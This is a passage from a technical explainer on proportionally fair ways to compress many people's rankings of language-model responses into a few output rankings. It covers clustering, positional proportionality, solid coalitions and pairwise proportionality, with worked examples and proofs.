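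An algorithm called Greedy Capture guarantees ρ = 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

1. Draw a ball around every possible centre and let all the balls grow at the same rate.
2. When a ball contains n/k people who do not yet have a centre, open that centre and assign those people to it.
3. Let the balls around open centres keep growing, and assign to them anyone else they reach.

To see where 1 + √2 comes from, suppose a group of n/k people would prefer an unopened centre y. Let r be the distance from y to its farthest member, j. By the time the balls reached radius r, some member i must already have had a centre x within distance r, or y would have opened. Let s be the distance from i to y. Moving to y improves i's distance by a factor of at most r/s. The route from j to x through y and i has length at most r + s + r, so j's distance improves by a factor of at most 2 + s/r. As s/r grows, the first bound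 falls and the second rises. They are equal at 1 + √2, so i and j can't both improve by more than that factor.

For rankings, distance is swap distance and the possible centres are all m! rankings. In the six-person example, Greedy Capture opens (1,2,3,4) and (2,1,3,4) at radius 0. At radius 2 it opens a compromise such as (4,1,3,2) for the last two people. The total distance is 3 instead of 2, a small increase for giving both pairs their own ranking. When there are too many candidates to list every ranking, a developer can allow only people's own rankings as centres. Kellerhals and Peters (2023) show in *Proportional Fairness in Clustering* that this weakens the guarantee only to ρ = 3.

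Chen, Fain and colleagues found that proportionality conflicted with the k-means objective on some datasets but not on others. Caragiannis, Micha and Shah (2024), in *Proportional Fairness in Non-Centroid Clustering*, report that traditional algorithms were highly unfair on real data, while Greedy Capture was considerably fairer and did only modestly worse on common clustering objectives. In the problem they studied, people care about the other members of their cluster instead of its centre, so the result may not carry over to rankings.

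This kind of fairness does not solve the 90/10 example, because it considers only each person's nearest centre. Once A and B are both in the output, nobody can get a closer one. *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (Aziz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with 10,000 people at one location, 1,000 at another, and 11 centres. Placing one centre at the large group and ten at the small one passes the test of Chen, Fain and colleagues.

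Kellerhals and Peters's own condition also counts how many centres a group gets. In the version for a fixed list of possible centres, if ℓ possible centres lie within distance y of every member of a group of at least ℓ·n/k people, then at least ℓ chosen centres must lie within y of some member. They recommend this condition for settings where the centres will have voting power, as in a small set of reward functions that vote on answers.

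The Expanding Approvals algorithm always satisfies it. Each person starts with a budget of k/n, and opening a centre costs 1. The balls grow as before, and a centre opens as soon as the people inside its ball can jointly pay for it. In the 90/10 example, each person has 0.1. If the list contains ten copies of every ranking, the 90 supporters of A can buy nine copies of A and the 10 supporters of B can buy one copy of B.

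This is clustering's best answer to the 90/10 problem, but its guarantee is limited because it relies on swap distance. The distance between two rankings is 1 whether they swap the top two responses or the bottom two, even though a language model mostly produces the top one. Halpern and colleagues instead propose guarantees about particular positions, coalitions and pairs.

### Proportional influence within one ranking

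Another line of research keeps a single output ranking and tries to give each input ranking influence over it in proportion to its weight. The Kemeny ranking does not do this, because any input ranking with more than half the weight becomes the output and the others have no influence.

Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, return to a neglected alternative to the Kemeny rule that minimises the weighted sum of squared swap distances. Suppose two rankings have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and disagree on ten pairs. If the output goes against the first ranking on x of these pairs, it goes against the second on 10 − x. The Kemeny rule minimises 0.7x + 0.3(10 − x), which gives x = 0, so the output follows the first ranking on all ten pairs. The squared rule minimises 0.7x² + 0.3(10 − x)², which gives x = 3, so the output follows the first ranking on seven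 pairs and the second on three.

With more than two input rankings, the squared rule is only approximately proportional. Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, gives an example with seven candidates (21 pairs) in which one input ranking has a weight of 10%. Its fair share is to agree with the output ranking on two pairs. It agrees with the squared rule's output on one pair and with the Kemeny output on none.

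His Proportional Sequential Borda rule always agrees with each input ranking on at least that ranking's share of the pairs, rounded down, and in this example it agrees with the small ranking on four pairs. The rule repeatedly places the candidate with the highest Borda score in the next position and removes that candidate. It then lowers each input ranking's weight in proportion to its contribution to the winner's score, so later positions depend more on rankings that contributed less. A variant, the Flow-adjusting Borda rule, extends the guarantee to groups with different rankings. If a group has a share α of the weight, the output orders at least a share α of all pairs, rounded down, the way some member of the group does, and that member can differ from pair to pair.

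These rules divide influence across pairs, so they cannot split a single pair, such as a and b in the earlier 60–40 example. The guarantees also don't determine which pairs a minority wins. Lederer and colleagues combine two rankings of six hotels, one by price with 90% of the weight and one by review score with 10%. The squared rule follows the review ranking on only one of the ten pairs where the two disagree, but that pair is the top two, so the hotel with the best reviews comes first. This is a reasonable compromise on a booking site, since the cheapest hotel is still second on the list. A language model trained on such a ranking would mostly give the first answer, so few users would see the second.

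## Preserving candidates' positions and voters' coalitions

With k output rankings, a minority can have whole rankings of its own instead of competing with the majority for places in a single list. Halpern and colleagues define two such guarantees and prove that, for every profile and every k, some output meets each of them. Positional proportionality protects responses that many people rank highly, and proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC) protects groups of people who share the same favorites. Under both, n/k of the n people are entitled to one output ranking, as in proportional clustering, but neither requires measuring distances between rankings or assigning people to groups.

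### Positional proportionality

Let r(c, ℓ) be the number of people who place candidate c in their top ℓ ranks. The candidate's quota at rank ℓ is

t(c, ℓ) = ⌊r(c, ℓ) · k/n⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. An output satisfies positional proportionality if, for every candidate c and every ℓ from 1 to m, at least t(c, ℓ) output rankings have c in their top ℓ ranks.

Suppose 100 annotators rank eight responses and k = 5, so every 20 people are entitled to one output ranking. A response that 47 people rank first must come first in at least two output rankings. If 83 people have it in their top three, it must be in the top three of at least four output rankings. These supporters may disagree about all the other responses.

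The quotas for first place matter most for a language model, which mostly gives the top response. The quotas for lower ranks matter if a system shows users several answers or combines the output rankings by voting. These quotas also limit how many output rankings can put a response last. If only 15 of the 100 people rank a response last, the other 85 have it in their top seven, so at least four of the five output rankings do too.

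In *Metritocracy*, Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues (2025) apply an earlier form of this idea to evaluating language models. They treat each evaluation metric as a ranking of models and look for a few metrics that represent a whole suite. Their version of the requirement above, which they call "positional representation", uses a general group size instead of n/k. They use "positional proportionality" for a different condition that also limits over-representation. Because they choose only among existing metrics, they sometimes need more than k to meet the requirement.

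### Filling a table

The algorithm for positional proportionality fills a table of m rows and k columns. Each column becomes an output ranking, so row ℓ holds the candidates at rank ℓ.

1. Compute all the quotas.
2. Go through the ranks from 1 to m. At rank ℓ, add enough copies of each candidate to bring its total to t(c, ℓ). Fill the cells from left to right, starting in the top row and moving down whenever a row is full.
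3. Rearrange the entries within each row so that every column contains each candidate exactly once.

Take the four-person profile again, with k = 2. A and B have the ranking (1,2,3), C has (2,3,1) and D has (3,1,2).

| Response | In the top 1 | In the top 2 | In the top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 people, quota 1 | 3 people, quota 1 | 4 people, quota 2 |
| 2 | 1 person, quota 0 | 3 people, quota 1 | 4 people, quota 2 |
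| 3 | 1 person, quota 0 | 2 people, quota 1 | 4 people, quota 2 |

At rank 1 we add one copy of response 1. At rank 2 we add one copy each of 2 and 3, and at rank 3 another copy of all three. The rows are therefore (1,2), (3,1) and (2,3). The columns, (1,3,2) and (2,1,3), are already complete rankings, so we don't need to rearrange anything.

The order in which we add candidates at the same rank is arbitrary. If we add 3 before 2 at rank 2, the rows are (1,3), (2,1) and (2,3), and the columns (1,2,2) and (3,1,3) are not rankings. Swapping the two entries in the last row gives (1,2,3) and (3,1,2). The outputs from the two orders both meet every quota, but one contains the exact rankings of A, B and D, while the other contains nobody's ranking.

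The procedure works for every profile because every copy can be placed by the rank at which it is due. Each person has ℓ candidates in their top ℓ ranks, so the numbers r(c, ℓ) add up to ℓn and the quotas at rank ℓ add up to at most ℓk. The first ℓ rows have ℓk cells, enough for every copy due by rank ℓ. At the last rank every quota is k, so the full table contains exactly k copies of each candidate. Rearranging a row keeps every copy at the same rank, so the quotas remain satisfied.

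Halpern and colleagues use Hall's marriage theorem to show that a suitable rearrangement always exists. By this theorem, every member of one set can be matched to a different compatible member of another exactly when any s members of the first set have at least s compatible partners between them. Here, a candidate is compatible with each row that contains it. Any s candidates have sk copies in the table, and a row has only k cells, so these copies occupy at least s rows. We can therefore match each candidate to a different row and move it to the front of that row, which makes the first column a complete ranking. The rest of the table has k − 1 columns and k − 1 copies of each candidate, so we can repeat the argument until every column is a ranking.

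The running time grows at most in proportion to nm + m^2.5·k. The first term comes from counting positions and the second from finding k matchings. With n = 1,000,000 people, m = 8 responses and k = 10 matchings, nm is eight million and m^2.5·k is only about 1,800, so almost all the time is spent reading the rankings to count positions.

### Proportionality for solid coalitions

Positional proportionality counts each response separately, so it can split up responses that the same people like. In the four-person profile, the output (1,3,2), (3,2,1) meets all the positional quotas. A and B, who are half the population, both have responses 1 and 2 as their top two, but neither output ranking does.

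Proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC) rules this out. The philosopher Michael Dummett introduced it in 1984 for elections in which n voters rank candidates for a committee with k seats. *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting* (Brill and Peters, 2023) gives the usual definition. A group of voters is a solid coalition for a set S of candidates if every voter in the group ranks all of S, in any order, above everyone else. If the group has at least t·n/k voters, the committee must include at least t candidates from S, or all of S if it has fewer than t. The single transferable vote, used for Scottish council elections, satisfies PSC.

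For ranking compression, Halpern and colleagues replace seats with whole rankings. Let n_S be the number of people whose top |S| candidates are exactly the set S, where |S| is the number of candidates in S. The quota of S is

q_S = ⌊n_S · k/n⌋,

and at least q_S output rankings must also have S as their top |S| candidates. In an election for five seats, a solid coalition of 60% for two candidates can claim only two seats, because it has no third candidate. In ranking compression with k = 5, it can claim three rankings, each with those two candidates on top.

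Suppose three of the eight responses are blunt and five are tactful. Of 100 annotators, 60 prefer every blunt response to every tactful one but disagree about which blunt response is best. With k = 5, PSC requires three output rankings to place the blunt responses in the top three positions. Positional proportionality requires only that each blunt response be in the top three of three output rankings, and the three rankings can differ from one response to another. A developer who uses PSC doesn't need to know that the responses differ in bluntness, or which annotators prefer blunt ones.

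Positional proportionality is more useful when people agree on one response and little else. If everyone ranks response a second and their first choices are split about equally among seven other responses, only about 14 people share the same top two. That is too few for PSC to protect the pair, but positional proportionality requires a to be in the top two of all five output rankings. Similarly, in the four-person profile, the output (1,2,3), (2,1,3) satisfies PSC but places response 3 last twice, although C and D both have it in their top two.

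### Routing rankings through a network

An output that satisfies PSC is harder to build, because a ranking that meets one set's quota may make it impossible to meet another set's. Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with six people, four responses and k = 3.

| Person | Ranking | Top one, top two and top three |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | (1,2,4,3) | {1}, {1,2}, {1,2,4} |
| P2 | (1,2,3,4) | {1}, {1,2}, {1,2,3} |
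| P3 | (4,3,1,2) | {4}, {3,4}, {1,3,4} |
| P4 | (3,4,1,2) | {3}, {3,4}, {1,3,4} |
| P5 | (3,2,1,4) | {3}, {2,3}, {1,2,3} |
| P6 | (4,2,1,3) | {4}, {2,4}, {1,2,4} |

Two people can claim one output ranking. Eight of the sets have two supporters each, so their quota is 1. The other two sets, {2,3} and {2,4}, have one supporter each, so their quota is 0.

A simple approach is to build one ranking at a time and always move to a set whose quota is still unmet. This could give (1,2,4,3) and then (3,4,1,2), which together meet six of the eight quotas. The remaining sets are {4} and {1,2,3}, and no ranking can meet both, because one that starts with 4 can't have 1, 2 and 3 as its top three. The mistake was to continue from {1,2} to {1,2,4} instead of {1,2,3}, but both sets had an unmet quota at that point, with no obvious reason to prefer either.

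The solution is to plan all the rankings together. We use a network with a junction for every set of candidates and a link from each set to every set formed by adding one candidate. A ranking is a route from the empty set to the full set. For example, (1,2,4,3) is the route ∅ → {1} → {1,2} → {1,2,4} → {1,2,3,4}. We need k routes such that at least q_S of them pass through each set S.

1. Send k/n of a unit of flow along each person's route. The total flow is k, and the amount through S is n_S·k/n, which is at least q_S.
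2. Change the flow so that every link carries a whole number of units, while the total stays at k and every quota remains satisfied.
3. Split the flow into k routes of one unit each and read each route as a ranking.

The first step meets every quota, but only by using fractions of rankings. In the example, each of the six people sends half a unit. We can round this flow by removing the half units sent by P1, P3 and P5 and adding half a unit to the routes of P2, P4 and P6. The set {1} loses half a unit from P1 and gains half from P2, so it still carries one. All eight sets with a quota of 1 still carry one unit in the same way. Only {2,3} and {2,4} change, and they have no quota.

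The output is (3,4,1,2), (1,2,3,4) and (4,2,1,3). The first ranking covers {3}, {3,4} and {1,3,4}, the second covers {1}, {1,2} and {1,2,3}, and the third covers {4} and {1,2,4}. Moving the flow in the opposite direction would give the rankings of P1, P3 and P5, which also satisfy PSC.

Such rounding is always possible by the integrality theorem for network flows. If every limit is a whole number and some fractional flow respects the limits, then some whole-number flow does too. To see why, suppose one link at a junction carries a fractional amount. Flow in must equal flow out, so either another link there is also fractional or the total through the junction is. If we follow these fractions from junction to junction, we eventually complete a loop, and we can shift flow around it without changing anything elsewhere. We stop shifting when some link or junction total first reaches a whole number.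 Since the quotas are whole numbers, no junction falls below its quota before then. Each shift leaves fewer fractions, so repeating the process eventually removes them all.

Halpern and colleagues find the whole-number flow with the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm, a standard method that increases the flow by at least one unit on each pass. The full network has 2^m junctions, but the algorithm uses only those on somebody's route, at most n(m+1) junctions and nm links. The quotas of all sets of the same size add up to at most k, so all the quotas together total at most k(m+1). About mk passes over about nm links take O(nm²k) time. Eight responses have only 256 subsets, so for short lists the network stays small however many people there are.

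In the six-person example, the output found above also meets every positional quota. Halpern and colleagues prove that one output can meet both guarantees whenever preferences are single-peaked, but their theorems do not settle whether this is possible for every profile.

### Small groups and rounding

Because the quotas round down, groups smaller than n/k may get nothing. With 100 people and k = 5, a group of 19 is guaranteed nothing, and a group of 39 is guaranteed no more than a group of 20. If each of eight responses is the favorite of 12 or 13 people, every quota for first place is zero, so no response is guaranteed a first place in the output rankings. Quotas for lower ranks and larger sets can still prevent one response from taking every first place, but they don't always. For example, if everyone who does not rank response a first ranks it second, five output rankings that all begin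 with a can satisfy either guarantee. With k = 9, each of the eight responses would be guaranteed at least one first place.

Evidence from elections suggests that large solid coalitions may be uncommon. *Proportional Representation in Practice* (Bardal, Brill and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,070 Scottish council elections, most with six to nine candidates for three or four seats. In 294 of them, every possible committee satisfied PSC. It also tested a majoritarian method that can give every seat to the side with barely more than half the voters, and the outcome violated PSC in only nine elections. PSC for rankings gives a coalition more than PSC for committees does, but it depends on the same solid coalitions. Annotators ranking a few responses might be more cohesive than Scottish voters, though there is no obvious reason to expect this.

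Bardal and colleagues suggest lowering the required group size when few groups reach it, and measuring how far an outcome satisfies the stronger condition. A developer could do the same for an output of k rankings and report the smallest group size at which the output meets every claim.

However, positional proportionality cannot be guaranteed in general under a lower threshold such as the Droop quota. Many election rules use this quota, which requires a group to have just over n/(k+1) people per seat. Suppose three people have the rankings (1,2,3), (2,3,1) and (3,1,2), and k = 1. Any two people are then enough to claim the single output ranking. Each response is in the top two for two people, so all three responses would have to be in the top two of the output ranking, but only two can be.

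Because the guarantees are minimums, they also allow over-representation, as Procaccia and colleagues note about their own version. In an extreme case, 100 people rank 11 responses and k = 10. Ten people rank response a first and the other 90 rank it last. Each of the other ten responses is in the top ℓ for exactly 10ℓ − 1 people, for every ℓ up to 10. A quota of ℓ requires 10ℓ people, so each of these responses has a quota of only ℓ − 1. Ten output rankings that all start with a and rotate the other responses behind it meet every positional quota, even though 90% of people rank a last.

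PSC excludes this output, because 90 people have the other ten responses as their top ten, so nine output rankings must place a last. The table-filling algorithm would not produce it either. It adds one copy of a at the first rank and the other nine at the last rank, so those nine end up at or near the bottom. A developer who wants a formal upper limit could use the two-sided condition of Procaccia and colleagues, which requires the share of output rankings that place a response in the top ℓ to be within ε of the share of people who do. In their setting, where the output must come from the existing rankings, meeting this condition can take on the order of log(m)/ε² rankings.

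### Near-agreement

PSC requires exact agreement on a set. In the blunt and tactful example, suppose one of the 60 annotators ranks a tactful response above a blunt one. The other 59 are still a solid coalition, but 59 × 5/100 is 2.95, so they can claim only two output rankings instead of three. If all 60 put a tactful response second, divided equally among the five tactful responses, at most 12 of them share any set containing all three blunt responses and one tactful one. PSC then does not protect the blunt responses as a set. Brill and Peters quote the economist Nicolaus Tideman's objection that such nearly solid support "counts for nothing".

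Positional proportionality handles this case better. All 60 people still rank every blunt response in their top four, so each blunt response must be in the top four of at least three output rankings.

Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, propose a version of PSC that weakens gradually. Let D be the set of outside candidates that at least one member of a group ranks above some candidate in S. If the group is large enough to claim ℓ seats on a committee, then the committee must contain at least

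min(|S|, ℓ − |D|)

members of S, or none if ℓ − |D| is negative. Each distinct outside candidate therefore costs the group at most one seat, however many members rank it highly.

Suppose 60 of 100 voters favor the same three candidates, but half of the 60 rank the same outsider above some of the three. For a committee of five, Micha and Kizilkaya use the Droop quota, so 60 voters can claim three seats. Ordinary PSC counts only the 30 voters who ranked the outsider below all three candidates, and it gives those candidates one seat. The robust version counts all 60 voters and gives the candidates two seats.

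No smaller penalty would work in general. Suppose k + 1 voters rank k + 1 candidates, and each ranking is a different rotation of the same order. Together the voters can claim k seats. Let S contain every candidate except one committee member, a. Since some voter ranks a first, D contains only a. The committee has k − 1 members other than a, so it would violate any guarantee that deducted less than one seat. Micha and Kizilkaya prove that their version can always be achieved for committees and for a single output ranking, but they do not study outputs of k rankings.

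### Whole rankings and missing information

A ranking may be missing from the output even when a group agrees on it exactly. Suppose two people rank four responses (1,2,3,4), two others rank them (2,1,4,3), and k = 2. Each pair can claim one output ranking, so the natural output is these two rankings, but (1,2,4,3) and (2,1,3,4) also meet every quota of both guarantees. All four people have {1,2} as their top two, so their routes through the network meet at that set, and the algorithm may continue either route along the other pair's links.

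This makes little difference if the system uses only the top response of each ranking, but it matters more if users choose the output ranking that suits them best. If the order of 1 and 2 depends on length and the order of 3 and 4 depends on tone, every user would have to give up one preference, even though an output of the same size could have satisfied both. A developer can reduce the problem by comparing several valid outputs and preferring one that contains common rankings unchanged.

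Both algorithms also need complete rankings, because pairwise comparisons are not enough. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives two profiles of six language models, a to f, with the same vote share for every pair. In one profile, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In the other, ten equally large groups have different rankings, but all rank f fourth. With k = 5, the first profile requires f to come first in two output rankings, while in the second the quota for f is zero at each of the top three ranks. An algorithm given only the vote shares cannot determine which requirement applies.

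Haghtalab and colleagues prove that even exact knowledge of how the population ranks every set of k candidates is not enough to check whether a committee of size k satisfies proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC).

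## Preserving pairwise preferences

Vote shares are too little information for the guarantees on positions and coalitions, but they are enough for the third guarantee that Halpern and colleagues propose. Pairwise proportionality protects people's preferences between two responses at a time. Let n(a, b) be the number of people who prefer a to b. For every pair, at least

q(a, b) = ⌊n(a, b) · k/n⌋

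output rankings must place a above b.

If k = 5 and people split 60–40 between a and b, the quotas are 3 and 2, so exactly three output rankings place a above b. If they split 52–48, both quotas are 2 and the fifth ranking can place either one higher. The two quotas for a pair always add up to k or k − 1. The share of output rankings that place a above b therefore differs from the vote share by less than 1/k.

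Pairwise proportionality thus limits over-representation, unlike the other two guarantees. In the earlier extreme case, all ten output rankings began with a response that 90 of 100 people ranked last. Those 90 people prefer every other response to it, so pairwise proportionality requires nine of the ten rankings to place each of those responses above it.

Compression can still reverse a narrow majority. In the 52–48 case, three of the five output rankings may match the minority's preference. An older line of research aims to preserve only the direction of each majority. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) defines the "majority dimension" of a pattern of majorities as the smallest number of voters who could produce it. This is a different form of compression because it treats a 51% majority and a 99% majority alike.

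### The three guarantees on one profile

The four-person profile contains (1,2,3) twice, (2,3,1) once and (3,1,2) once. With k = 2, a pairwise preference needs two supporters for a quota of 1. Pairwise proportionality therefore requires ranking alternative 1 above alternative 2 at least once, alternative 2 above alternative 3 at least once, and alternatives 1 and 3 in each order exactly once.

Halpern and colleagues use this profile to show that none of the three guarantees implies another. The first three outputs in the table are theirs, and each satisfies exactly one guarantee.

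| Output | Positional | Pairwise | PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,3,2), (3,2,1) | Yes | No: 2 is never above 3 | No: 1 and 2 are never the top two |
| (2,1,3), (3,1,2) | No: 1 is never first | Yes | No: 1 is never first |
| (1,2,3), (2,1,3) | No: 3 is never in the top two | No: 3 is never above 1 | Yes |
| (1,2,3), (2,3,1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last output satisfies all three guarantees, so they are compatible here. It also has the smallest possible total swap distance, but clustering does not reliably find outputs that satisfy all three. In the earlier six-person example with k = 3, the output with the smallest total distance violates both positional proportionality and PSC because it never puts response 2 first, although two people do.

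The second output shows the main weakness of pairwise proportionality for language models. Half the people rank response 1 first, but neither output ranking puts it first, so a policy that mostly gives the top-ranked response would hardly ever produce response 1.

A set of rankings can also satisfy pairwise proportionality while misrepresenting voters' full rankings. In Haghtalab and colleagues' two profiles of six language models, each pair of models has the same vote share in both. With k = 5, three copies of the ranking from a to f and two copies of its reverse satisfy pairwise proportionality for both profiles. This output represents the first profile perfectly, but in the second profile everyone ranks f fourth, and f comes first in two of the five output rankings.

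### Why some profiles have no valid output

Positional proportionality and PSC are always achievable, but pairwise proportionality is sometimes impossible. Halpern and colleagues prove that for every k of at least 2 and every n of at least k + 2, there is a profile of n people's rankings for which no k output rankings meet all the pairwise quotas.

When k = 2, a majority cycle alone does not prevent two rankings from meeting every quota, even though no single ranking can follow every majority. A quota of 2 requires everyone to agree on a pair. If no pair is unanimous, any ranking together with its reverse meets every quota, because each order of each pair appears once. Majority cycles are common in theory. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if at least three labellers rank responses uniformly at random, the probability of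 a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

A counterexample for k = 2 must therefore combine unanimous preferences with divided ones. Halpern and colleagues call a requirement strong if all the people agree on it, so both output rankings must obey it. A requirement is weak if at least half of the people, but not all, agree on it, so only one output ranking must obey it. We can draw each requirement as an arrow from the candidate that belongs higher to the other candidate.

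Once we choose the first output ranking, the second must satisfy every strong arrow and every weak arrow that the first violates. This is impossible if the first violates all the weak arrows in some cycle, because the second would then have to satisfy the whole cycle and place a candidate above itself. Otherwise, the arrows that the second must satisfy contain no cycle, so we can sort the candidates to satisfy them all. Two output rankings can therefore meet all the quotas exactly when some ranking satisfies every strong arrow and at least one weak arrow in each cycle.

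### A counterexample with 24 candidates

For n = 4 and k = 2, Halpern and colleagues build a profile in which no ranking passes this test. They divide 24 candidates into four cycles of six. In the first cycle, the weak arrows are 1 → 2, 3 → 4 and 5 → 6, and the strong arrows are 2 → 3, 4 → 5 and 6 → 1. Candidates 7 to 12, 13 to 18 and 19 to 24 form the other three cycles in the same way.

Strong arrows also link each cycle to the next, and the fourth to the first. Each even-numbered candidate in one cycle must rank above every odd-numbered candidate in the next.

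Now suppose that a ranking obeys all the strong arrows and at least one weak arrow in each cycle. Say that it places 1 above 2, 7 above 8, 13 above 14 and 19 above 20. The links between the cycles place 2 above 7, 8 above 13, 14 above 19 and 20 above 1. Together these requirements give

1 ≻ 2 ≻ 7 ≻ 8 ≻ 13 ≻ 14 ≻ 19 ≻ 20 ≻ 1,

which is impossible. Choosing other weak arrows doesn't help, because the links cover every even-numbered candidate in one cycle and every odd-numbered candidate in the next. Any ranking that obeys the strong arrows must therefore break all three weak arrows in at least one cycle, and no second ranking can make up for that.

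We still need to find four people whose preferences create these arrows. The table lists their rankings from best (left) to worst (right).

| Person | Top three | Next six | Next six | Next six | Bottom three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2, 4, 6 | 12, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 16, 17, 18, 13, 14, 15 | 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 19 | 1, 3, 5 |
| P2 | 8, 10, 12 | 18, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17 | 22, 23, 24, 19, 20, 21 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1 | 7, 9, 11 |
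| P3 | 14, 16, 18 | 24, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23 | 4, 5, 6, 1, 2, 3 | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 7 | 13, 15, 17 |
| P4 | 20, 22, 24 | 6, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 10, 11, 12, 7, 8, 9 | 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 13 | 19, 21, 23 |

P3 and P4 prefer 1 to 2, while P1 and P2 prefer 2 to 1, so the arrow from 1 to 2 is weak. All four prefer 2 to 3, so that arrow is strong. The other arrows follow the same pattern. Each person splits one cycle between the top and the bottom of their ranking and goes through each of the other three from a different starting point.

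### How likely failure is in practice

The limits in the theorem are tight. If k = 1, only unanimous preferences have a quota, and any one person's ranking respects them. If n = k, the output can copy the input. If n = k + 1, we can leave out any one person. Since t·n/k is more than t, a preference with a quota of t has at least t + 1 supporters, so at least t of them remain.

The counterexample needs far more candidates than annotators usually rank. For n = 4 and k = 2, Halpern and colleagues searched exhaustively and found that a valid output always exists with up to seven candidates. When k divides n, their general construction uses 2n(n/k + 1) candidates, or 4,200 for 100 people and k = 5. Smaller counterexamples may exist, since the construction is designed to make the proof work, not to minimize the number of candidates.

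Halpern and colleagues conclude that a valid output probably exists in most cases when the numbers are small, which seems right for a prompt with a handful of responses. But the search covered only four people and two output rankings, so it is weak evidence about k = 10. A larger k creates more kinds of requirement, such as a preference that nine of ten rankings must share.

The paper leaves open whether valid outputs exist with high probability when people's rankings come from a random distribution. The question is easy to answer when a very large number of people rank a fixed set of responses uniformly at random, because nearly every vote share is then close to 50%. Half the output rankings can copy an arbitrary ranking and the other half its reverse, with one extra copy of either if k is odd. Real annotators agree much more than this, so the more useful test would be a distribution that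 mixes strong agreement with real division.

### Candidates on a line

Pairwise proportionality is always achievable when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the candidates can be placed on a line so that each person likes them less the further they are, in either direction, from that person's favorite. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give the example of housemates choosing a thermostat setting. The condition is quite restrictive, because only 2^(m−1) rankings of m candidates fit a given line. For eight responses, that is 128 of the 40,320 possible rankings.

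Suppose the candidates are numbered 1 to m from left to right. Halpern and colleagues build one output ranking for each d from 1 to k.

1. Draw an arrow from a candidate to another on its right if the quota for that preference is at least d. Draw an arrow from a candidate to another on its left if the quota is at least k − d + 1.
2. Take the leftmost candidate without a position. If it has no arrow to another unplaced candidate, put it in the lowest free position. Otherwise, put the rightmost unplaced candidate there.
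3. Repeat step 2 until the ranking is complete.

Suppose four people have the rankings (1,2,3), (2,1,3), (2,3,1) and (3,2,1), and let k = 2. Three people prefer 2 to 1, three prefer 2 to 3, two prefer 1 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. Each of these four preferences has a quota of 1. The preferences for 1 over 2 and for 3 over 2, which one person each holds, have a quota of 0.

For d = 1, the arrows are 1 → 3 and 2 → 3. Candidate 1 has an arrow to 3, so 3 goes last. Candidate 1 has no arrow to 2, so it goes second, and the ranking is (2,1,3). For d = 2, the arrows are 2 → 1 and 3 → 1. Candidate 1 has no outgoing arrow, so it goes last. Candidate 2 has no arrow to 3, so it goes second, and the ranking is (3,2,1).

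These two rankings satisfy all three guarantees. Response 2 is in the top two of both rankings, as it is for all four people. Each coalition of two also gets its preferred top pair, which is responses 1 and 2 for the first two people and responses 2 and 3 for the other two.

The procedure works because step 2 can always place a candidate. Let a be the leftmost unplaced candidate and b the rightmost. If a has an arrow to some candidate c on its right, at least d·n/k people prefer a to c. Their favorites must lie to the left of c, so they also prefer a to b. If b also had an arrow to a candidate on its left, at least (k − d + 1)·n/k people would prefer b to a by the same argument. The two groups would add up to more than n people, which is impossible, so at least one of a and b is safe to place.

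If a preference for a left candidate over a right one has quota t, it gives an arrow for each d from 1 to t, so the first t rankings place the left candidate above the right one. If the preference is for the right candidate, the last t rankings place that candidate higher. Halpern and colleagues prove that the same output also always satisfies positional proportionality and PSC, and that every output ranking is single-peaked on the same line.

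The algorithm uses only the pairwise quotas and the order of the candidates. A developer who knew that preferences were single-peaked along a particular line could therefore meet all three guarantees from pairwise vote shares, without collecting complete rankings. Haghtalab and colleagues' impossibility result does not apply here because it allows any preference profile, not only single-peaked ones.

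### People on a line

The other favorable case is single-crossing preferences, where the people themselves can be ordered so that, for any two candidates, everyone who prefers one comes before everyone who prefers the other. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, people are ordered by income, and if one person prefers a higher tax rate to a lower one, everyone poorer should too.

For this case, Halpern and colleagues' method outputs the rankings of the people at positions ⌈d·n/k⌉ for d = 1 to k. With 100 people and k = 5, these are the 20th, 40th, 60th, 80th and 100th people. The 60 people who prefer a to b are consecutive, and any 60 consecutive people include at least three of these five.

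This generalizes the representative voter theorem, which Elkind and colleagues attribute to Rothstein. Under this theorem, when the number of people is odd, the middle person agrees with the majority on every pair. Taking people at regular intervals preserves the approximate size of the majority as well as its direction.

The output also satisfies PSC, because people who rank the same set of candidates at the top are consecutive. It may violate positional proportionality, because people who have a particular response in their top two may not be consecutive.

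In the previous algorithm's example, the four people are already in a suitable order. Taking the second and fourth gives (2,1,3) and (3,2,1), the same output as before. The two structures often overlap like this, but neither implies the other.

### Whether preferences over responses fit a line

Some disagreements about responses plausibly fit one of these patterns. For example, preferences over length may well be single-peaked. With three responses, this only requires that nobody rank the one of middle length last, as *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) points out for a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing candidate.

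People who differ only in how they trade off two values can be ordered on a line. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) attributes some disagreement between annotators to the different weights they give to values such as safety and helpfulness. Suppose each person scores a response as w · safety + (1 − w) · helpfulness, and people differ only in w. As w rises from 0 to 1, the difference between the scores of two responses changes sign at most once, so preferences are single-crossing. The order of people by w is the same for every prompt, so the same k people could represent the population on all prompts.

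These preferences need not be single-peaked. Let response a score 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, let c score 0 and 1, and let b score 0.4 on both. People who care almost only about safety rank c last, and those who care almost only about helpfulness rank a last. People who weight the two about equally rank b last, because its weighted score is 0.4 while a and c each get about 0.5. If preferences were single-peaked, the responses could be placed on a line so that only the two at the ends ever came last, so no line fits all these people. A developer can therefore rule out single-peaked preferences by finding three different responses that each come last for somebody.

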